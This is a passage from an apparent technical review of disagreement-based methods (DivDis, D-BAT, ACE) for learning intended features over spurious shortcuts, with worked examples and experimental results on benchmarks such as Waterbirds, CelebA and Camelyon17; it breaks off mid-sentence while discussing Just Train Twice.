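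The animal and background rules differ on only 20 of the 100 photos. If both models give their answers a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.02 on each of those 20 photos and 3.9 on each of the other 80. At a probability of 0.999, the penalty on each of the 80 rises to 6.2, and it grows without limit as the models approach certainty. D-BAT thus penalizes the correct pair most on the photos where both rules are right.

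The weight on the penalty, α, determines how much this matters. Suppose the first model follows the background rule with complete certainty. Suppose also that the second can learn any probability for each kind of photo, but can't tell a source photo of a cow on grass from a target photo of one. Let q be the probability it gives to the right answer on the familiar kinds of photo. Its average loss is then −ln q − 0.8α ln(1 − q), provided it contradicts the first model on the 20 mixed photos. This is lowest at

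q = 1 / (1 + 0.8α).

With α at 0.01, q is 0.992 and the second model follows the animal rule with little loss of confidence. With α at 1, q is 0.56, and above 1.25 the second model starts to give wrong answers on the source photos. A small weight seems to prevent this but also weakens the pressure on the 20 photos where the second model has to overcome its simplicity bias. Daniels and colleagues expect the best weight to depend on the mix rate, which the makers don't know.

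Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both models at once, but found this unstable. It also tended to produce two fairly complex rules and miss the simplest one, which they wanted to keep because it may be the intended one. Daniels and colleagues object that training in sequence works badly when the first model has no strong preference for one feature. A first model that weighs animal and background about equally might label some cows on sand "cow" and others "camel". A second model that contradicts it on every photo would then classify by neither animal nor background.

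Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simplified setting where color and shape both match the label on every source example. If the first model uses only color, a second model that minimizes the D-BAT loss uses only shape. The proof depends on unlabeled examples in which color and shape indicate different classes.

### ACE: disagreement on a limited share

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) requires the heads to disagree on only some of the target photos. It takes a preset lower bound on the mix rate and penalizes the heads only on that share of the photos. By default, it splits this share equally between the two kinds of disagreement, "cow, camel" and "camel, cow", so a bound of 0.2 gives each kind 10 of the 100 photos.

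One round of training works as follows:

1. For every target photo, ACE multiplies the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". It selects the 10 photos with the highest products.
2. It does the same for "camel" from the first head and "cow" from the second, and selects 10 more.
3. It treats these answers as if they were correct labels. On the first 10 photos, the loss is the average of −ln p₁(cow) − ln p₂(camel), and on the other 10 it is the average of −ln p₁(camel) − ln p₂(cow).
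4. It adjusts the network to lower this loss and the label loss on the source photos, and then selects again.

The heads differ slightly at first because their starting weights are random. ACE selects the photos where the heads differ most and increases those differences, so it is a form of self-training in which each head's pseudo-labels come from disagreement. The other 80 photos add nothing to the penalty, so the heads can agree on them.

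If the heads follow the animal and background rules with certainty, ACE selects the 10 cows on sand and the 10 camels on grass, and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for any smaller bound. With a bound of 0.5, ACE has to select 25 photos for each kind of disagreement, and the two rules agree on 15 of each 25. If the heads were 99% confident, the average loss on each set of 25 would be about 2.8, and it would grow without limit as their confidence approached 100%.

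Training the heads to make confident predictions also moves their decision boundaries away from the selected photos and into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help if the features people care about form separate clusters, an assumption also made in the theorem on self-training.

ACE selects photos within small batches (64 target images in the image experiments). If the bound equals the true mix rate, some batches will by chance contain too few mixed photos, and ACE will penalize the correct pair on them. This is a reason to set the bound somewhat below the best estimate of that rate. Daniels and colleagues also raise the bound gradually from zero during training, which helped most when the final bound was too high for the data.

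The even split between the two kinds of disagreement can also be wrong. If the 20 mixed photos were 19 cows on sand and one camel on grass, ACE would look for 10 camels on grass when there is only one. A variant selects the 20 most likely disagreements, regardless of kind. It worked better than separate bounds on datasets with uneven groups and worse on datasets with even ones.

The makers still have to choose the bound, and Daniels and colleagues list this as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with many bounds and measuring the total loss on held-out photos, which requires no target labels. The loss should stay about the same until the bound passes the true mix rate and then rise, so the makers can pick the highest bound before the rise. This signal was very strong on synthetic images and moderate on more realistic ones. However, the cutoff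 for what counts as a rise was ad hoc and chosen after seeing the true mix rates and test results. The procedure also requires many training runs.

### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

The difference between the methods on the 100 photos follows from a general result. Daniels and colleagues call a loss proper if the correct pair of rules achieves the lowest possible value. They prove when this holds for two classes, two rules and a complete correlation in the source data:

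| Method | Mix rate at which the correct pair has the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| DivDis | a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, which is 0.5 if either rule answers "cow" on half the photos |
| D-BAT | 1 |
| ACE | Any, if each kind of disagreement is at least as common as its bound |

In the first row, a and b are the shares of target photos that each rule labels "cow". The formula gives the rate at which two independent rules with these shares would differ. If 90% of the target animals were cows and 90% of the photos showed grass, the best mix rate for DivDis would be 0.18, not 0.5. In a dataset of celebrity photos with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the best mix rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.96 as Daniels and colleagues changed the composition of the target data.

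Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, work out what the methods learn instead when the mix rate is wrong. In their example, each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square around the origin. The intended rule assigns class 1 to points on the right (x₁ > 0), and the spurious rule assigns it to points in the lower half (x₂ < 0). The labeled points all lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. Every classifier is a straight line through the origin, and the first one is assumed to have learned the spurious rule. The proposition describes the second classifier for D-BAT and for a version of DivDis that also trains in sequence:

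| Mix rate of the unlabeled points | Second classifier with D-BAT | Second classifier with sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intended rule | A diagonal line that mixes both features |
| 0.5 | The opposite of the spurious rule | The intended rule |

With a mix rate of 1, the intended rule disagrees with the first classifier on every unlabeled point, which is what D-BAT trains for. DivDis trains the second classifier to be independent of the first, and the intended rule disagrees too often for that, so DivDis learns a diagonal boundary that disagrees with the first classifier on half the points. With a mix rate of 0.5, the intended rule is independent of the first classifier, so it fits DivDis's objective. D-BAT still trains for disagreement on every unlabeled point and learns a rule that misclassifies every labeled point.

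Between these two cases, the sequential DivDis boundary turns gradually. At a mix rate of 0.75, it lies at about 56 degrees to the horizontal, while the intended boundary is at 90 degrees. In the proof for D-BAT, the second classifier jumps to the opposite rule as soon as the mix rate falls below 1, because a single agreement between two completely certain classifiers makes the penalty infinite. This step is questionable because a certain but wrong answer on a labeled point would also have an infinite loss under the usual logarithmic formula. The outcome should then depend on α, as it did in the calculation for the 100 photos. Benoit and colleagues found that trained D-BAT classifiers turned gradually and reached the opposite rule when α was large enough.

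The proposition does not cover DivDis in its original form, where the heads train together. In tests on the same example, DivDis recovered both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the intended rule at 1. In tests on images, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, even with α tuned separately for each mix rate. The proposition covers only mix rates from 0.5 to 1, so it does not apply to the cow and camel photos, which have a mix rate of 0.2. Of the three methods, only ACE has a guarantee that can apply to those photos.

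That guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because other pairs can have the lowest loss too. Suppose all the source photos were taken in daylight with one camera. The target photos come from a new camera, and half of those on each background were taken at dusk. The following pairs all label every source photo correctly:

| First head | Second head | Photos on which they differ | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty | ACE penalty |
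|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 0 | 0.69 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Background | Animal | 20 | 0.19 | unlimited | 0 |
| Background | Background, reversed at dusk | 50 | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
| Background | Background, reversed for the new camera | 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

DivDis favors the pair that differs at dusk over the correct one, and D-BAT favors the pair that differs by camera. ACE, with a bound of 0.1 for each kind of disagreement, does not distinguish among the last three pairs. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge, as their second fundamental limitation, that heads may disagree because of an unrelated feature as long as they fit the source labels. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the same danger for D-BAT, which fails when telling source from target data is easier than learning a new feature.

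Daniels and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by penalizing differences between the network's internal representations of source and target photos. If the network represented photos from both cameras in the same way, a head could not reverse its answers for only one camera. But too strong a penalty might also hide real differences, such as cows on sand appearing only in the target photos.

### Why diversity alone is not enough

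Training more classifiers covers more possibilities but does not guarantee that any of them is right. Benoit and colleagues' second proposition shows that, for a target set of N examples with two classes, there can be 2N − 1 classifiers of which any two agree on at most half the examples and none is right on more than half. For the 100 photos, that would be 199 classifiers.

Four photos are enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose the correct answers are cow, cow, camel, camel, and consider these six classifiers:

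| Photo | Correct | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cow | cow | camel | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| 2 | cow | cow | camel | camel | cow | camel | cow |
| 3 | camel | cow | camel | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| 4 | camel | cow | camel | camel | cow | cow | camel |

Any two of them agree on two photos or on none, and each is right on exactly two. A seventh gets every photo wrong, which brings the total to 2 × 4 − 1. For larger sets, the proof uses the Hadamard code, which has 2N strings of N zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least half their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change how many positions any two strings differ in, so one can turn any string into the correct labeling. The other 2N − 1 strings then differ from the correct labeling in at least half their positions. A similar construction works for some tasks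 with more than two classes.

The proposition requires classifiers that can label the target photos in any way while fitting the source labels. Large neural networks come close to this. The 100 target photos have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, about 10³⁰, and the source labels rule out none of them if the network can tell the target photos apart. Even if the heads label the 80 familiar photos correctly, ACE with a bound of 0.1 for each kind of disagreement leaves 184,756 ways to divide the 20 mixed photos between "cow, camel" and "camel, cow". All of them have zero loss, but only two correspond to the animal and background rules, one for each order of the heads.

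The methods can still work with two heads because a network learns a division by animal or by scenery much more easily than an arbitrary one. Restricting the rules a classifier can learn narrows the possibilities further. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear classifiers on a two-dimensional task, the lines together covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the labels. Networks that can represent almost any labeling have too many possible solutions to cover this way, so the result depends on which rules the network learns most easily.

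Benoit and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a labeling suits a network. They trained two copies of the network on the labeling from different starting weights and counted how often the copies agreed on new examples. Arbitrary labelings lead to low agreement because the network finds no pattern to extend. The disagreement penalty could have led to low agreement too, but the rules that DivDis and D-BAT found had high agreement, so they were natural for the network as well as different.

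This dependence on the network is a drawback, because a rule that is natural for one design may not be for another. Benoit and colleagues built a dataset from ordinary photos in which two different rules matched the correct label on every training example. A simple network tended to learn one rule, and a ResNet-18, a common image network, tended to learn the other. They then ran D-BAT on both networks with the same labeled photos and two different unlabeled sets. When the unlabeled data contradicted the simple network's rule, the simple network did well and the ResNet-18 did little better than chance. When the unlabeled data contradicted the ResNet-18's rule, the results were reversed, so neither network was better in general.

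Pretraining, the earlier training that gives a network its starting weights, also mattered. On two standard image datasets, the gap between the best and second-best combination of design and pretraining was 10 to 20 percentage points, and no combination was best on both. Giving the second-best combination up to five heads did not close the gap. More heads can help when there are more features to find. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis needed four heads to do well on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label. People building a real classifier would not know in advance how many heads it needed.

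### Choosing among the heads

Once the heads differ, someone has to select one. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do it.

In active querying, the makers rank the target photos by how much the heads' probabilities differ, label the top-ranked photos, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. If the heads have learned the animal and background rules, the 20 mixed photos rank highest, and one label is enough to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments.

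In random querying, the makers label photos chosen at random. They can do this before training, but most labels are wasted on photos that both heads get right. With 20 mixed photos among 100, it takes 13 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Lee and colleagues also prove a general bound. To pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

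m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random examples, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, a difference of 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 220 labels, more than twice the number of photos. The bound has to cover heads that make scattered errors, so it greatly overstates the need when one head is always right. It also says nothing about active querying, since it assumes random labels.

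The third approach requires no target labels. The classifier's makers can apply a tool such as Grad-CAM to the source photos to see which parts of each image contributed most to a prediction. If one head responds to the cow and the other to the grass, a person who knows the classifier's purpose can choose between them, even though both heads predict "cow". If the dataset already has outlines drawn around the animals, a program could compare the highlighted regions with those outlines. Later experiments examine how well people make such choices.

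All three approaches supply information that the labeled and unlabeled photos lack. The animal team and the terrain team could use the same trained heads and choose different ones. But choosing between heads can't fix a failure in training. If one head follows the background rule and the other reverses it at dusk, the makers will pick the better of two bad rules. They may not notice if they look only at which head scored higher, so the chosen head's accuracy on the labeled photos matters too.

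The makers can also keep all the heads. Pagliardini and colleagues average the models' probabilities, which gives values near one half where confident models disagree. On the 100 photos, the averaged classifier would be confident about 80 and uncertain about the 20 mixed ones, which the makers could send to a person. The makers then avoid choosing a rule, but someone has to label mixed photos for as long as the classifier is in use.

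### Diversity without unlabeled data

Some methods look for different features using only the labeled photos. They compare gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input changes the output. If two classifiers have perpendicular gradients, the small changes that most affect one have no effect on the other.

*Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu et al., 2023) applies this idea inside a single network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them through components called attention heads. For each pair of heads and each patch, the method computes the cosine similarity c of the two heads' gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. It adds the average of c² to the ordinary loss as a penalty. The heads specialized to some extent without this penalty, and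 more so with it.

These methods don't require guessing a mix rate, and they train without target photos, so the classifiers cannot differ just by telling source from target photos. But perpendicular gradients do not guarantee different features, since two classifiers could respond to different patches of the same grass. The results can also depend on image size. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier gradient method by Damien Teney and colleagues on the images made of four pictures. It found several of the features at the original resolution, but only the simplest one when the width and height doubled. DivDis, which compares answers instead of gradients, was much less affected, but the gradient method did better than DivDis on the original images when it could train up to 96 separate models.

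Methods that avoid unlabeled data in training still need outside information. Nicolicioiu and colleagues chose which attention head to keep by measuring accuracy on labeled examples from the target setting, and they describe the results as an upper bound on what a practical selection method could achieve.

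## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers usually test whether disagreement training recovers the intended rule by planting a shortcut, a spurious feature they know about in advance. They start with a dataset that records two attributes for each example, such as the bird and the background in Waterbirds, and remove every source example in which the two conflict. The background then predicts the label perfectly. They train classifiers on the remaining examples and on unlabeled examples in which the attributes sometimes conflict, then measure accuracy on labeled examples of every combination of attributes.

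Worst-group accuracy is easy to interpret in this design. With two classes, a classifier that uses only the background scores 0% on the worst group, one that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect bird classifier scores 100%.

### DivDis on completely correlated data

Lee and colleagues built completely correlated versions of three datasets, marked "CC". The source photos in Waterbirds-CC show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. CelebA photos are labeled for 40 attributes. Researchers can pair almost any two of these, and Lee and colleagues chose four pairs. In MultiNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" and "nothing", so a classifier can do well by spotting those words.

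The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly.

| Intended feature | Planted shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (Waterbirds-CC) | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open (CelebA) | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
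| Labeled "attractive" (CelebA) | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair (CelebA) | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup (CelebA) | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences (MultiNLI-CC) | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks. The exception was wavy hair, where ordinary training reached 71.9% and DivDis did slightly worse. With ordinary training, the network had apparently learned a good deal about hair despite the planted shortcut, so a perfect correlation in the data does not guarantee that a network will rely on the shortcut.

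Ordinary training and group DRO are weak baselines here because neither uses the unlabeled examples, and the labeled data contains no exceptions to the shortcut for group DRO to upweight. Lee and colleagues expected both to fail. They also compared DivDis with ensembles, or sets of separately trained networks. On Waterbirds-CC, a plain ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using target labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, so little of DivDis's advantage comes from its use of those labels. An earlier method that makes the networks' gradients differ scored 33.4%.

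Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on images from Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias, each of which joins a digit and a vehicle. In the labeled images, zeros came with cars and ones with trucks, and the vehicle was the intended feature. The unlabeled images paired digits and vehicles at random. Ordinary training did no better than guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. The difference narrowed as they added more labeled images that broke this pairing, and it disappeared when digits and vehicles were unrelated in the labeled data too.

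### What four labels can do

DivDis needs some target labels to choose between its heads, so Lee and colleagues compared it with two other ways of using such labels. One adds labeled examples from the rare groups to the source data and trains as usual. The other, deep feature reweighting, trains a network on the source data and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis did better with 4 target labels than either method did with 128.

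DivDis uses the labels only to choose the better of two finished classifiers, which is much easier than learning a new rule from them, as the other methods do. It also learns from the whole unlabeled target set, which the other methods ignore. Still, the result matters in practice because photos are often easy to collect and expensive to label. On the joined digit and vehicle images, one label was enough when Lee and colleagues picked the image on which the heads differed most, and 32 were enough when they picked images at random.

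The unlabeled set for Waterbirds-CC also suits DivDis, because Lee and colleagues used the original validation photos, which have the mix rate of 0.5 that the DivDis penalty favors. DivDis therefore scored 82.4% under good conditions. A random collection of bird photos would contain far fewer in which the bird and background conflict.

### D-BAT on joined images and unfamiliar ones

Pagliardini and colleagues planted shortcuts in three sets of images. In one, each handwritten digit had its own color. The other two joined a zero or a one to a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and the digit was the shortcut. They ran each test twice, first with unlabeled images like the test images and then with unlabeled images from other categories. In the second version of the vehicle test, for example, the unlabeled images joined the digits to pictures of frogs and cats.

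| Intended feature | Ordinary training | D-BAT, similar unlabeled images | D-BAT, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of colored digit | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

For the colored digits, the last column comes from a version with only five digits to recognize, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%. D-BAT learned the shapes of these digits even though the unlabeled images showed only the other five. With vehicles, most of the gain disappeared. Unlabeled data from the wrong categories can be enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but it doesn't do so reliably.

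The digit was unrelated to the clothing or vehicle in the test images, so the mix rate for the middle column was about 0.5. The correct pair of rules has the lowest D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 1, but D-BAT still did well in that column, probably because Pagliardini and colleagues gave the disagreement penalty little weight. Daniels and colleagues note that the weights they found effective were between 0.0001 and 0.01.

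D-BAT's gains were smaller on data without a complete correlation between shortcut and label. On the original Waterbirds, it raised average accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. On Office-Home, a set of photos and drawings of 65 kinds of household and office objects, its better single model scored 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between models can be used to detect unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles of four models on five categories of photo, used five other categories as the unlabeled data for D-BAT, and then tested the ensembles on photos from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these photos a probability above 0.9 for some category, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate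 on the familiar categories, at 91.2% compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

### Changing the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues changed only the mix rate of the unlabeled data. Accuracy on the joined digit and vehicle images was highest at a mix rate of 1 for D-BAT and 0.5 for DivDis, and it fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where hair color was the intended feature and gender was the shortcut. Benoit and colleagues used the sequential version of DivDis for this experiment.

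| Mix rate of unlabeled photos | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

These are average accuracies, so accuracy in the worst group could have changed more. Each method did best at its predicted mix rate, but by only one or two points. The largest drop came at a mix rate of 0, where the unlabeled photos contain no conflicts.

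Daniels and colleagues tested ACE more broadly in 2025, on six tasks with complete correlations, including Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI. They set the mix rate of each task to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran ACE with assumed lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. For each pair of heads, they used labeled test data to match one head with the intended feature and the other with the spurious feature. They then averaged the two heads' accuracies on their matched features and compared this average with that of ordinary training.

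ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1. Its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common, although its guarantee still held. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, including the rates that suit DivDis and D-BAT, but it did poorly on this combined measure when the true mix rate was below its bound. D-BAT's median result was low at every mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to tasks in which neither feature was much simpler than the other.

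The worst-group results fit the theory less well. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did about as well as or better than every other method across the mix rates, including rates below the bound. A bound that is too high therefore seems less harmful in practice than the formula suggests, at least for the accuracy of the intended rule. This may be partly because ACE's bound increases gradually during training.

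### Ambiguous faces

Low mix rates matter because conflicts may be rare in the data a model is used on after release. Aligned AI, a company where some of ACE's developers work, focused on low mix rates in its HappyFaces benchmark. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled images, the word always matches the expression. In the unlabeled images, the two sometimes conflict, and an algorithm has to produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression.

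*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* defines an algorithm's score as its average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Accuracy of 75% or less is weak evidence of success because an algorithm can reach 75% without separating the features. If the word and expression conflict in half the test images, two classifiers that both read the word will be right about every word and half the expressions, which averages 75%. The range excludes the mix rate of around 50% that suits DivDis, a method the company compared with an early one of its own.

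In HappyFaces, unlike in the tests on Waterbirds-CC, neither feature is the right one. The algorithm has to find both, and a person can then label an ambiguous image to show which was intended. This is closer to the case of the two teams who want to sort the same cow and camel photos in different ways. But anyone who looks at the images can see both features and could crop out the word, so the benchmark is informative only if the algorithm's developers don't use that knowledge.

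### Whether the other head reveals the shortcut

A head that has learned the shortcut is useless as a bird classifier, but if it sorts photos cleanly by background, its makers can look at its answers and discover that background predicts their labels. Daniels and colleagues measured this on the original Waterbirds, where the labeled photos include a few exceptions. The table gives average accuracy for birds and backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy for birds.

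| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and ACE with a bound of 0.5 classified birds about equally well. Their worst-group scores differed by three points, which is small given that DivDis's score varied by about eight points between runs. ACE was clearly better at classifying backgrounds (90.7% versus 72.9%), so comparing DivDis's two heads would show the shortcut less clearly.

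The same thing happened on Waterbirds and CelebA when the spurious feature was completely correlated with the label. DivDis was more accurate on the intended feature than on the spurious one, even though models trained the ordinary way rely more on the spurious one. The reason is unclear.

When Daniels and colleagues gave the second head the correct background labels for the source photos, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. This supports their view that D-BAT does badly when its first model mixes the two features, but someone looking for an unknown feature wouldn't have labels for it.

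When some labeled examples break the spurious correlation, methods that look for those exceptions are an alternative to disagreement training. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on the original Waterbirds, close to the 86.7% of *Just Train Twice*, when both could use group labels for tuning. On the original CelebA, DivDis reached only 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*.

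### The choice of network

The planted shortcut stays the same when researchers switch networks, but the results can change completely. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of network design and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC, always keeping the better classifier of two for DivDis and the second one for D-BAT. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
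|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on labeled photos | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on labeled photos | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

Without pretraining, both methods did worse than guessing on the worst group. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, did not predict how well it would work in these experiments. The transformer with MAE pretraining had the highest ImageNet accuracy but did much worse here than the best network.

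On Office-Home, DivDis's better head was less accurate than ordinary training with seven of the ten networks, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 55.5% to 10.3%. Office-Home has no planted shortcut, and its target images differ mainly in style, so disagreement training may have had little to correct. In such cases, the penalty can evidently reduce accuracy greatly.

Training more classifiers did not help. When D-BAT used its second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, the third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, compared with 57% for the second. DivDis's accuracy dropped when it trained as many as 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training minimizes the penalty poorly when the penalty is averaged over so many pairs of heads.

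The best network also depends on the unlabeled data, as Benoit and colleagues found in their experiment with two misleading rules, one that suits a simple network and one that suits a ResNet-18. These are D-BAT's accuracies with each unlabeled set:

| Unlabeled photos always contradict | Simple network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The simple network's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

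Guessing would score 50%. Each network succeeded when the unlabeled photos contradicted the rule it had learned first, because D-BAT's training then favored the correct rule for the second model. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the unlabeled data from one set to the other, the advantage shifted steadily from one network to the other. A vision transformer and a ResNet-18 showed the same reversal, but less sharply.

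They designed this data to produce the reversal, so it does not show how often such reversals happen in practice. It does show that a company could not assume the best network in one test would remain the best when new unlabeled data arrived.

### Why DivDis scores differ between papers

Lee and colleagues report 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, while Benoit and colleagues report 70.5% with the same kind of pretrained network. The two groups used different images. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds from its source photos, and Benoit and colleagues used the copy in WILDS, a public collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions. Benoit and colleagues also turned off data augmentation, the random alterations to training photos that DivDis normally uses, to make the comparison with D-BAT fair.

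These choices affected ordinary training even more. It scored 7.0% in Lee and colleagues' experiments and 30.1% in Benoit and colleagues', a 23-point difference unrelated to disagreement. DivDis's gain over ordinary training was therefore 75 points in the first paper and 40 in the second. Both gains are large, so Benoit and colleagues partly replicated the original result, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of the gain in other settings.

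On the original Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for DivDis, while Daniels and colleagues reported 67.7%. Tuning probably explains some of the gap. Lee and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings behind the 85.6% result, and accuracy fell to 81.0% when they tuned for average target accuracy. Daniels and colleagues used no target labels for tuning and reused settings from their tests on complete correlations.

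The papers also disagree about whether DivDis needs target labels for tuning. Lee and colleagues varied the penalty weights on the original Waterbirds and found that settings with high accuracy on held-out source photos also did well on the worst target group. They concluded that labeled source data is enough. Daniels and colleagues object that tuning on source data should fail when background and bird type are perfectly correlated, because a classifier that uses only the background also gets every source photo right. In their tests, DivDis's loss on source data was roughly unrelated to its accuracy on target data.

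They instead chose settings by the total loss on held-out source and target photos, which they also suggest for choosing ACE's bound. For ACE, this total tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it worked well only when the mix rate suited the method. This gives ACE a practical advantage that the accuracy tables don't show, because anyone using these methods on an unknown shortcut will have to choose settings without being able to measure test accuracy.

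### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Patients with a drain | Patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.904 | 0.717 |
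| Pseudo-labeling | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis slightly improved the result for untreated patients, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.187 to 0.165. If drains cause most of the gap, the chosen head still relied on them heavily. Lee and colleagues also selected the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed drains, which requires someone to know about the drains and mark them. Although the shortcut arose naturally, the experiment did not test whether DivDis can find an unknown one.

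Camelyon17 comes closer to such a test. It contains microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to recognize tumors in images from a hospital that supplied no labeled data. Hospitals may prepare and scan tissue differently, but no one planted a feature that matches the labels. Lee and colleagues used about 456,000 labeled and 600,000 unlabeled images, and took the results for other methods from the benchmark's developers.

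| Method | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% |
| CORAL | 77.9% |
| NoisyStudent | 86.7% |
| DivDis | 90.4% |
| D-BAT, unlabeled images from a different hospital | 88.8% |
| D-BAT, unlabeled images from the test hospital | 93.1% |

NoisyStudent and FixMatch are self-training methods, and CORAL makes a network's internal representations of source and target images more alike. The D-BAT figures come from Pagliardini and colleagues, who measured 80.3% for ordinary training. DivDis used the benchmark's unlabeled validation images, which they describe as coming from a different hospital than the test images. The DivDis result is therefore most comparable to D-BAT's 88.8%, and the two differ by no more than the variation between runs.

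This is the best evidence that disagreement training can help with a large, natural change in the data. DivDis and D-BAT both beat strong methods that also learn from unlabeled images, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain. However, DivDis normally uses 16 target labels to choose a head.

The accuracy figures alone do not show why the methods worked. On Waterbirds-CC, higher worst-group accuracy means that the classifier relies less on background, because the researchers know that background is the only planted difference between the groups. Camelyon17 has no such groups, so the better head may have stopped using some feature of one hospital's slides, or it may have learned more about tumors while still using that feature. To find out, researchers would have to identify a candidate feature and run a reliance test on it.

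Planted shortcuts also tend to be features people can name, such as a background, a digit or a written word. In Benoit and colleagues' two-network experiment, however, an automated search produced the misleading rules by looking for ways of dividing the photos that a network learns easily, and such rules need not match any human category. D-BAT could still avoid one of these rules when the unlabeled photos contradicted it. But a person inspecting a head that followed such a rule might not recognize the feature it used, and would then need labeled target photos to reject the head.

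## Experiments that infer hidden groups and retrain

If a few of the labeled photos show cows on sand, the model's developers could use them to counter the background shortcut, but nobody has recorded which photos those are. Many methods for this situation train a model in the ordinary way, use its behavior to guess which examples go against the shortcut, and then train again with more weight on those examples. Every example has a class label, and only the attribute annotations, such as the background, are missing.

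### Guessing from a model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* trains a model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how well such mistakes pick out the exceptions. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a share ρ of the examples, and the briefly trained model follows that feature in all but a share ε of cases. The share of exceptions among its mistakes is then

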